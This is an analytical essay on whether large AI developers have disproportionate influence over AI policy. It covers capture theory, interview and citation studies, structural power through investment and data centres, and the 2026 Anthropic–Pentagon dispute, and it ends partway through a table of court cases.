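# Do large AI companies have disproportionate influence over policy and over what the public knows about frontier AI risk?

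## What is disproportionate influence, and how can it be measured?

Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the day. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control over the systems. Governments have begun to write laws about that risk, and they rely on the developers for much of what they know about it. Critics believe that this reliance and the companies' money give the developers too much influence over the law and over what officials and the public believe about the danger. Others reply that the companies know the technology best, disagree among themselves, and lose some of their fights over policy.

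Influence is disproportionate when a group has more effect on policy or belief than its numbers, its stake or the quality of its arguments would give it. These standards can lead to different conclusions. A frontier developer employs few people compared with the number its models affect, so by numbers it deserves very little say. It has a lot of money at stake, but other people have their jobs or their safety at stake, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. On a narrow technical question, such as whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous capability, its engineers may have the best argument. Lawrence Baxter, writing about financial regulation, used a working definition of capture that includes "heavily disproportionate influence" by one interest group, to the "improper disadvantage, or exclusion" of others whom the rules also cover. Applying this definition depends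 largely on judging what is improper, which lobbying registers do not record.

### Taking part, influencing and capturing

Companies take part in policy-making by meeting legislators, testifying at hearings, joining advisory bodies or submitting written comments. In the United States, anyone may comment on a federal agency's proposed rule, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the rule. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study by researchers at RAND and Harvard, describes some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need the companies' technical knowledge.

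A company has influenced a decision if the policymaker did something they would not otherwise have done. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* argues that most claims of influence are hard to support for this reason: "Lobbying is observable; influence is not." Even a regulator's open acknowledgement of a company's argument is weak evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. The researcher, Love, found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly comments from well-resourced groups, and Love's explanation is that they were building a record that would stand up in court. The paper also reviews work by Susan Yackee and co-authors,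 which did find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. The general literature on rule-making therefore does not settle the question.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators consistently serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only if the policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, a bad policy that no company asked for is an ordinary mistake. A company that persuades a legislator to drop a badly drafted clause has influenced the law, but this is good lobbying rather than capture.

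### Stigler's theory and Carpenter's objection

The economist George Stigler formalised the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In what Engstrom (2013) calls the classic account, this happens because each firm has far more at stake than each citizen. Suppose a rule saves ten firms a hundred million dollars each and costs every citizen three or four dollars. The firms have good reason to hire lawyers, while citizens have little reason to read the draft. For much the same reason, organised business tends to prevail on matters that few voters follow, which political scientists call quiet politics.

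Stigler was thinking of too much regulation of the wrong kind, in which established firms obtain price-fixing or licences that keep newcomers out. Later scholars widened the term "regulatory capture" to include rules that are too weak and rules that nobody enforces. Wei and colleagues use the wider sense and note that most commentators on AI still use Stigler's. The wider sense seems to me to describe how industries behave, but it has a drawback.

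Under this standard, a developer that asks for licensing rules and a developer that asks for no law at all can both be accused of capture. Either request may harm the public. But the accuser has to say beforehand which law the public interest calls for, or else every position a company takes becomes evidence of capture.

People use the word "capture" loosely. Reiss (2014) called it a "discussion ender", because once a critic has called an agency captured, listeners presume that its results are bad. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill of 2010, a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote that regulation had obviously failed, that the responsible agency had been a rubber stamp for BP, and that this was a striking case of capture. Carpenter and Moss, who collected the column with other such charges, thought they might be quite plausible, but a regulatory failure is weak evidence that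 capture caused it. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) argued that the losers of a policy fight are readier than the winners to call the process captured, and tested the idea on 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. Wei and colleagues list the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the corporate actors whose charges of capture appear to serve their own interests.

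The main objection to the capture literature comes from the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Several generations of researchers have shown that the decisions of agencies and legislatures correlate with what the regulated industry wanted, but Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argue that few have shown the correlation to be capture, and they call the field's evidentiary standards "rather low". The correlation could have other causes. Legislators may be representing voters who work in the industry. A regulator may have good reason to give weight to some feature of the firms. Or the industry and the public may want the same thing, as when a frontier developer and the public both want its model files protected from theft.

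### What a proof would need

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler of Carpenter and Moss's book on the subject, gives their definition of capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Proving capture therefore requires showing that policy shifted away from the public interest, that the industry intended this, and that some mechanism connects the intention to the result. It also requires a counterfactual, a defensible estimate of what policymakers would have done if the industry had not intervened.

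The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In an article that ProMarket republished, Carpenter proposed to look for it in the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture is then a departure from what the statute intended. This works tolerably well for an agency with an old and settled mandate, but badly for frontier AI, where much of the fight is over whether there will be a statute at all and what its purpose should be. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what goals AI regulation should serve, they collected 14. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts otherwise named a range of goals, including innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. Two honest observers who favor different goals could look at the same weak law and disagree on whether the public had lost anything.

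Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent, so it would exclude structural power. For example, a government might go easy on AI companies because its economy or armed forces depend on them, even if no lobbyist ever asks it to. This could still be disproportionate influence, but a study that looks only for capture in the strict sense would miss it.

No one can observe what a legislature would have done without lobbying, so estimates of influence have to rely on comparisons with earlier drafts of the same law, similar laws in places where the companies were less active, and provisions on which the companies were divided. All of these comparisons are imperfect. For example, a clause that was removed after a company's letter might have been removed anyway.

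Carpenter does not conclude from this that capture is rare or not worth looking for. In the ProMarket article he placed it on a spectrum. In strong cases the industry effectively writes and carries out the policy, and in weaker ones it pushes an agency some way from the statute's purpose. He gave US medical device regulation as an example of weak capture. He also complained that there are no agreed measurements or warning signs. Moss and Carpenter likewise concluded that capture is neither absolute nor one-dimensional. For AI, this means that whether the companies have captured the regulators is usually too coarse a question, and that a modest, well-documented shift in one provision is better evidence than a sweeping charge.

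### What the experts said in 2024

Most of what passes between companies and officials is private, which is a good reason to ask the people who see some of it. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each of 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were present and former congressional staff, academics and other researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States and four in the European Union or the United Kingdom. All were anonymous. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add to it, and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time. The researchers then coded the transcripts. The channels that came up most often were these:

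| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measurements and regulatory approaches policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Direct contact with policymakers, from formal lobbying to private dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing resources or the promotion of like-minded scholars | 10 |
| Information management | Sharing, withholding or slanting information about AI systems | 9 |
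| Status | Policymakers adopt the views of people they regard as experts or admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence on journalists and coverage | 7 |

Four interviewees considered donations and gifts important. Only one mentioned procedural obstruction, such as stalling the work of a standards committee.

The channels are clearer from the examples than from the numbers. Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included companies telling officials that regulation would lose the United States an arms race with China, and companies publishing voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they can produce statistics that nobody on the other side can match. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft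 as a policy executive, and that Microsoft became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. The aide's move and Microsoft's advantage in access are documented, but it is unknown whether the second seat led any senator to act differently.

Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described, and one of the three thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They were concerned about a high level of industry influence, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding more than that.

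The counts are only a record of informed opinion. The researchers found interviewees through lists, searches and referrals, and approached nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. This left out the people with the most direct knowledge of what the companies intended, as well as those most likely to dispute the findings. The interviewees could also see the table of channels, which made them more likely to mention items from it. A channel named by 15 experts may have less effect on the law than one named by four, because interviews can show that a mechanism exists and how it works in a particular office but are much worse at showing the size of its effect. When the interviews took place, no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so the experts had little to say about enforcement. Some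 of the less often named channels, especially election money, may have grown since.

### Information capture, tested on public comments

One form of capture has had a more direct test. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined "information capture" for control over a regulatory decision that a party gains through the volume or technical complexity of the information it supplies. An agency with a small staff receives thousands of pages from well-funded participants, and in the end it works within their account because it has no means of checking it. (Wei and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for agenda-setting and the withholding of information as well. Wagner's kind appears in their list as "information overload", and one interviewee brought it up.)

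Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the extraction against comments they had annotated by hand. Comments from governments, civil society organisations, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were also no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

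This result is evidence against a popular claim, but it has limits. The business group's 709 comments come from all kinds of firms, and frontier developers are only a part of it. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may write informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations. Citation counts are also a poor measure of the kind of information that worries people most in this field. When a developer tells an agency how its unreleased model behaves, it has nothing to cite, and nobody else can check what it says. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, which a study of comments can't measure.

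### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, takes a different approach based on counting. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation. From these meetings and earlier work on the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries, they built a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The categories are direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and economic threats; conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to the companies or own shares in them; market influence, such as setting standards in closed consortia; elusion of law, from disregarding statutes to bribery; and epistemic and discourse influence, including sponsored research, publicity campaigns, hype and playing down harms.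 The paper's "Big AI" includes Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as the frontier developers.

Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. The final count was 249 instances. Epistemic and discourse influence was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law, which mostly involved disputing or disregarding antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour rules. In 49 of the articles, the team also found a narrative used to justify the conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), then that it is red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

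How far can these numbers bear weight? The articles came from two places. The researchers drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that experts had collected and shared in a private forum, a set deliberately made up of stories about regulation and narrative capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The two groups look very different:

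| | Experts' collection (25 articles) | Reuters search (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was thirteen times as common in the articles picked by concerned experts as in the Reuters sample. The Reuters figure better reflects ordinary coverage, but both columns cover only what journalists reported, so neither measures how much lobbying there is. Lobbying happens every week and seldom makes a Reuters headline.

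Agreement between the two annotators was low at first. Working separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. An exact match is a demanding standard when there are 27 labels and an article can have several, so the low number of exact matches is less of a concern than the 35 articles with no overlap. Both annotators belonged to the team that had drawn up the categories and written the codebook, yet they still chose entirely different labels for those articles. They then discussed every disagreement, settled on a common set of labels, and dropped those on which they could not agree. This is an accepted procedure for interpretive work, and it removes slips and misread definitions. But the resulting agreement comes from discussion, so it gives little assurance that two outsiders would arrive at a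 count close to 249.

Some of the labels also presuppose that the company is at fault. To mark "misinterpret laws", an annotator must already believe that the company's reading of the law is wrong, which may be the question before a court. "Ethics washing" requires a judgement that a company's safety measures are not meaningful, and "speculative studies" that its research is below standard. These judgements may be correct, but an argument about capture has to establish them, and here they are entered as data. Elusion of law raises a separate problem, because breaking a privacy law does not in itself change the law or the regulator. Birhane and colleagues answer that constant violation with weak enforcement can become the law in practice. This is a serious point, but it needs evidence about the enforcers, which a report of the violation does not provide. Finally, ten of the 27 mechanisms belong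 to epistemic and discourse influence, so that category had more chances than any other to rank first.

Birhane and colleagues state that their study is descriptive and does not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also acknowledge that news coverage may itself reflect the industry's framing. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat corporate capture of AI regulation as an emergency is stronger than their counts can support. Their list of mechanisms is more likely to hold up, and it is a good guide to where to look for capture.

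### Tests for a claim of influence

Suppose a frontier developer writes a letter objecting to a state bill's requirement to test AI models. A month later, the legislature removes the requirement, and a newspaper reports that the company gutted the bill. What should a reader ask about that claim?

- Did anyone else want the deletion? Universities, small firms or the governor's budget office may have asked for it too, and in that case the letter may have counted for little.
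- What would have happened without the letter? Earlier drafts, the sponsor's account and the fate of the same clause in another state are all better evidence than the order of events.
- By what route did the company's wish reach the text? Meeting records, emails and proposed amendments can show this. A general reference to the company's wealth cannot.
- Was the public worse off, by a standard that the critic named before seeing the result? The bill's own stated purpose will often do.
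- Which companies wanted it? If another frontier developer supported the duty, then one firm won and another lost, and "the industry" did neither.
- Did the company get more than others got for comparable arguments? The answer needs a comparison with the requests that civil society groups, academics and workers made on the same bill.
- Would the critic also have called it capture if the company had supported the testing duty and the legislature had kept it? On Stigler's theory that could be capture as well, so the critic needs a reason that tells the two cases apart.
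- How many of the company's other objections failed? If its letter asked for twelve changes and the legislature made one, the deletion is still a fact, but a story that mentions only the deletion will give a false idea of the company's power.

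## Does market power give AI companies political power?

Structural power is the influence a company has because the economy or the state depends on it. Unlike a letter to a legislature, it may leave no record. The best-known account is the chapter "The Privileged Position of Business" in the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. Governments cannot order them to do these things, but voters blame governments when growth and jobs disappear. Officials therefore have a reason to offer firms what they want and to avoid rules that might deter them, even if no firm has asked for anything. In a later article, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes governments automatically. When a policy makes investment less attractive, firms cut back for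 ordinary commercial reasons and the government takes the blame.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this explained how owners of capital get their way even where business leaders and officials are different people, which studies of elites had missed. The reviewer also agreed with Lindblom that business is not just another interest group. Businesses that dislike a new law can put growth at risk by not investing, which a church, for example, cannot do.

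Paster asks in *Theory* how, if business is so privileged, capitalist countries came to have social benefits and workers' participation rights, which raise labour costs and restrict employers. Structural power must be stronger in some conditions than in others. For frontier developers to have much of it, there should be few of them, they should spend heavily, officials should believe that growth and share prices depend on that spending, and the companies should be able to move it elsewhere.

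### Suppliers and spending

Developers usually describe their size by run rate, a projection of a year's revenue from recent sales. Anthropic's was $81 billion at 31 October 2026, according to its stock-market listing filing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal story (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). Both figures are unaudited and higher than actual sales would suggest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, or $68 billion and $40 billion over a full year. The comparison is also rough because the two companies have counted revenue differently.

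Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have alternatives. In September data cited by Khaleej Times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense platform, and Anthropic's Claude Fable took about 8%. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to make more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A customer refused by one developer could usually go to another. Developers would therefore have to act together to withhold AI services, and an agreement to do so would raise antitrust problems.

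The investment is more concentrated than the sales. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's blog, added up the capital spending that the four largest spenders planned for 2026:

| | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
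| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

These plans cover all of the companies' capital spending, some of which has nothing to do with AI. Amazon and Microsoft are on the list mainly because they build data centres and rent them out, while Google and Meta also train frontier models. The investment that governments want to keep therefore comes partly from frontier developers and partly from firms that rent computing to them.

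### Growth and share prices

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists infer its effect from categories such as software and computer equipment. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That was about a third of the quarter's 2.1% annual growth rate. Investment firms tend to give higher figures. Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo, put AI's contribution to recent growth at about 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

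Much of the equipment behind the AI boom comes from abroad. A server made in Asia counts as investment when a US company installs it, but is then subtracted as an import when GDP is calculated. US growth reached 3.4% in the third quarter and investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found from revised data that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors took away. His calculation left out data centre and power station construction, where more of the work is domestic. Even so, the economy depends on the boom less than the headline investment figures suggest.

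Lindblom's mechanism works if officials believe the economists, whether or not the economists are right. President Trump praised the third-quarter numbers to reporters. The year before, in November 2025, he had argued that AI investment made the US economy the "hottest" in the world and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow it down, according to Mugglehead, a small news outlet. This is about as close as public statements come to showing structural power, since a president gave investment as his reason for opposing regulation. It is still weak evidence, because the companies' lobbyists were making the same argument, and a politician who already disliked regulation would find growth a convenient reason to give.

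Share prices create another kind of dependence. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* noted that consumer spending was growing at 3.8% while total real wages had risen only 0.6% over a year, and concluded that richer households were probably spending their gains from shares. If so, a crash in AI shares would hurt shops and restaurants as well as investors. More people now have money at stake too, because index-tracking funds buy AI shares for savers who never chose to invest in AI. After Anthropic listed in November, one research firm estimated that these funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

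This gives a government reason to fear a crash, but less clearly a reason to go easy on the companies. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value in one day at the end of October. Investors were worried about how much the companies were spending, and no AI safety law was involved. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors also expected a regulatory crackdown from the Democratic Congress due to take office in January. Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had planned to ask, so the prospect of regulation had not driven capital away by then.

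### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. EU politicians objected, and the commissioner Thierry Breton spoke of blackmail. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. The threat did not keep these duties out of the Act, though OpenAI's ordinary lobbying may have softened them.

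Threats like this one are hard to believe because the company would lose a large market to its rivals. A company that hasn't yet chosen a site for a data centre or factory is in a much better position. It can tell five counties that it is considering all of them, and it loses very little by turning one down. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* describes a case closer to this, applying Lindblom's theory to dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a car factory. Structural power over AI ought to be strongest where a town or state badly wants a facility that could go somewhere else.

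### Data centres as a test case

Data centres are a fair test of the theory, because companies offer governments the kind of investment Lindblom had in mind and ask for land, electricity and tax breaks in return. Supporters promise growth and jobs. *5 reasons why tech-led business investment is pulling the US economy forward* (Capital Analytics Associates, 2026) says that Meta's $1.5 billion data centre in Gallatin, Tennessee, created hundreds of jobs. Capital Analytics Associates is a business-promotion outlet, and the article quotes the head of the local development agency. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, Meta spent more than $1.5 million per job.

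Many towns have decided that data centres are a bad bargain. Residents often learn of a project late. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The New Republic that people get involved because a proposal has appeared overnight (*Data Centers Are the Enemy We've All Been Waiting For*). Residents complain of diesel generators, water use and higher electricity bills. Local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). In a New York Times column that Low (2026) reposted, Tressie Cottom reported that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and that more than half supported a national ban. The opposition crosses party lines. Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor of Florida, promised to protect the state's families from data centres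 (Heffernan, 2026).

The industry suffered a major defeat in Texas, a state with a Republican governor and a very large number of planned data centres. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre applying to connect to the power grid, and approvals had to wait until the audit was done (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), paused approvals to power up data centres of 75 megawatts or more the same day. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. He said the next legislature would work to "eliminate any financial incentives" for them (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*, 2026).

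The August order threatened to delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The environmental regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, two weeks after the midterm elections and before ERCOT had finished its audit. The timing raises the suspicion that the permit halt was meant to please voters, though the governor's office said permits resumed because ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the separate pause on grid connections. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the utility commissioners were to discuss them a week later.

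Texas's queue for grid connections helps explain why Abbott could do this. It held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. In September ERCOT, the grid operator, left 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts out of its first group study. The head of the utility commission had already said that much of the demand would never arrive. Because grid connections are scarcer than investors, Texas can turn some applicants away, which a poor county with only one applicant can't do.

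Data centres then became an issue in the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) lists voter opposition to data centres among the factors that shaped key races. Voters were also concerned about fuel prices, inflation and the war with Iran, so nobody can say how many seats the issue decided. But politicians in both parties evidently thought it safer to campaign against data centres than for them, the opposite of what a simple version of Lindblom's theory predicts.

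This does not show that voters will also defeat the companies on frontier risk. People notice a data centre because it is next to their homes and may affect their bills. Very few people follow the wording of a duty to test AI models, so that wording is a matter for quiet politics, like the accounting standards Ramanna discusses in *Thin Political Markets*.

### Do data-centre fights miss the point?

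The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think fights over data centres may even help AI companies. Their July 2026 essay, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, argues that a focus on buildings hides the larger problem of the companies' concentrated wealth and political influence. They wrote that the companies can tolerate losing a good share of their proposals, because opponents tend to defeat speculative projects that might never have been built. Serious, well-funded projects usually survive. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement, and the project went ahead. A few lost sites also matter little to companies that hope to capture the value of whole industries, such as software, design and legal services. Schneier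 and Sanders want campaigners to also demand taxes on AI computing, state regulation, publicly controlled AI and public financing of elections.

Their point about speculative projects fits what ERCOT found in Texas. The suggestion that companies are "banking on" the protests is a guess about motives, and they offer no evidence for it. They also wrote before the Texas pause and the midterms, so they had not seen what effect the protests could have statewide or in a national election. Brookings instead saw the same fights as a proxy for public anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. On that reading, zoning meetings are where many people first ask who controls the technology. The new Congress will be a better test of the two views, because members who campaigned against data centres will have to decide whether they also care about liability, testing and the companies' money.

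### Rivals with common interests

AI companies disagree on many laws. Backers of OpenAI prefer federal rules without interference from the states, while Anthropic favours a heavier regulatory framework, and super PACs linked to the two companies have spent millions on opposite sides of the same primary. Officials can use these disagreements. If one developer tells a legislator that a proposed safety test is impossible, a rival that already runs the test may be able to give the best reply. Rivalry also makes it riskier for a company to leave a market, as OpenAI would have found if it had left Europe. Rivalry weakens the industry most when a rule burdens some companies more than others and at least one company publicly supports it.

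Competition between AI companies does much less to limit their political power when a rule would cost all of them money. They all want cheap electricity, quick permits and low taxes on computing, whichever model wins. A common threat can bring them together quickly. Within weeks of the Texas governor pausing environmental permitting for data centers, the law firm Holland & Knight had set up a Texas Data Center Association to give the industry "a coordinated voice" (Holland & Knight, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Environmental Permitting*, 2026).

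Rival AI companies are also each other's suppliers, customers and shareholders. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the maker of the competing Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its listing, and Meta is one of its largest customers. Schneier and Sanders call Anthropic and OpenAI "fundamentally on the same side politically". That is too strong for testing and state regulation, but more plausible for policies that would reduce the use of computing. A tax on computing that hurt Anthropic would also reduce the sales of Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI. A legislator can probably find a frontier developer to support a testing duty, but would have much more trouble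 finding one to support that tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a partial exception because he has called on the industry to slow the development of more powerful models, though his company has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing.

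## Does national-security importance favour the companies or the government?

Companies can also gain structural power from the state's need for security. If soldiers, intelligence officers and cyber defenders depend on a few developers' models, officials have a reason to protect those developers. But officials also want to control technology they consider vital to security, and they have strong tools to do it. The government buys the models, licenses exports, classifies information and, in an emergency, can order production.

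### The race with China

The best-known security argument against regulation is that the country with the most capable AI will gain a military and economic advantage, and that safety rules help China by slowing American developers while Chinese developers press ahead. OpenAI used a version of this argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. It pointed to China's progress and proposed that federal law override state AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also appealed to American dominance in AI. This does not show that OpenAI persuaded him, since he had already revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office.

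The race with China is a stronger argument against some rules than others. A developer could lose its lead while waiting a year for a licence, but publishing the results of tests it already runs would delay it very little. Nobody can judge whether the race is a good reason to reject a rule without an estimate of how many months the rule would delay developers. China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, though the rules are mostly about content.

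Some regulation would also help the United States in a race with China. A duty to protect model files from theft would make them harder for China to copy, and limits on chip exports slow Chinese developers. In the same 2025 consultation, Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls. Its request deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's, because Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them and competes with the Chinese developers the controls would slow.

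### How much the government depends on the companies

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

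Replacing a model takes time. When Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Claude, he gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a small website, cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war.

The companies also hire people who know how the Department works. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her move probably gives OpenAI better access, but access alone is not evidence of influence.

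The government seems to depend on frontier developers as a group much more than on any one of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but also that he had many other vendors to choose from.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The two sides fell out in autumn 2025 over the terms for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

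The Department replied that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company that supplies AI for critical missions makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but the court cases were about whether it also justified the penalties that followed.

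On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

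Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off access within days. In early March Hegseth's department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, one of which defines the term as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department based the designation on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. One of his reasons was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and told him they were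 "very close here".

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results:

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
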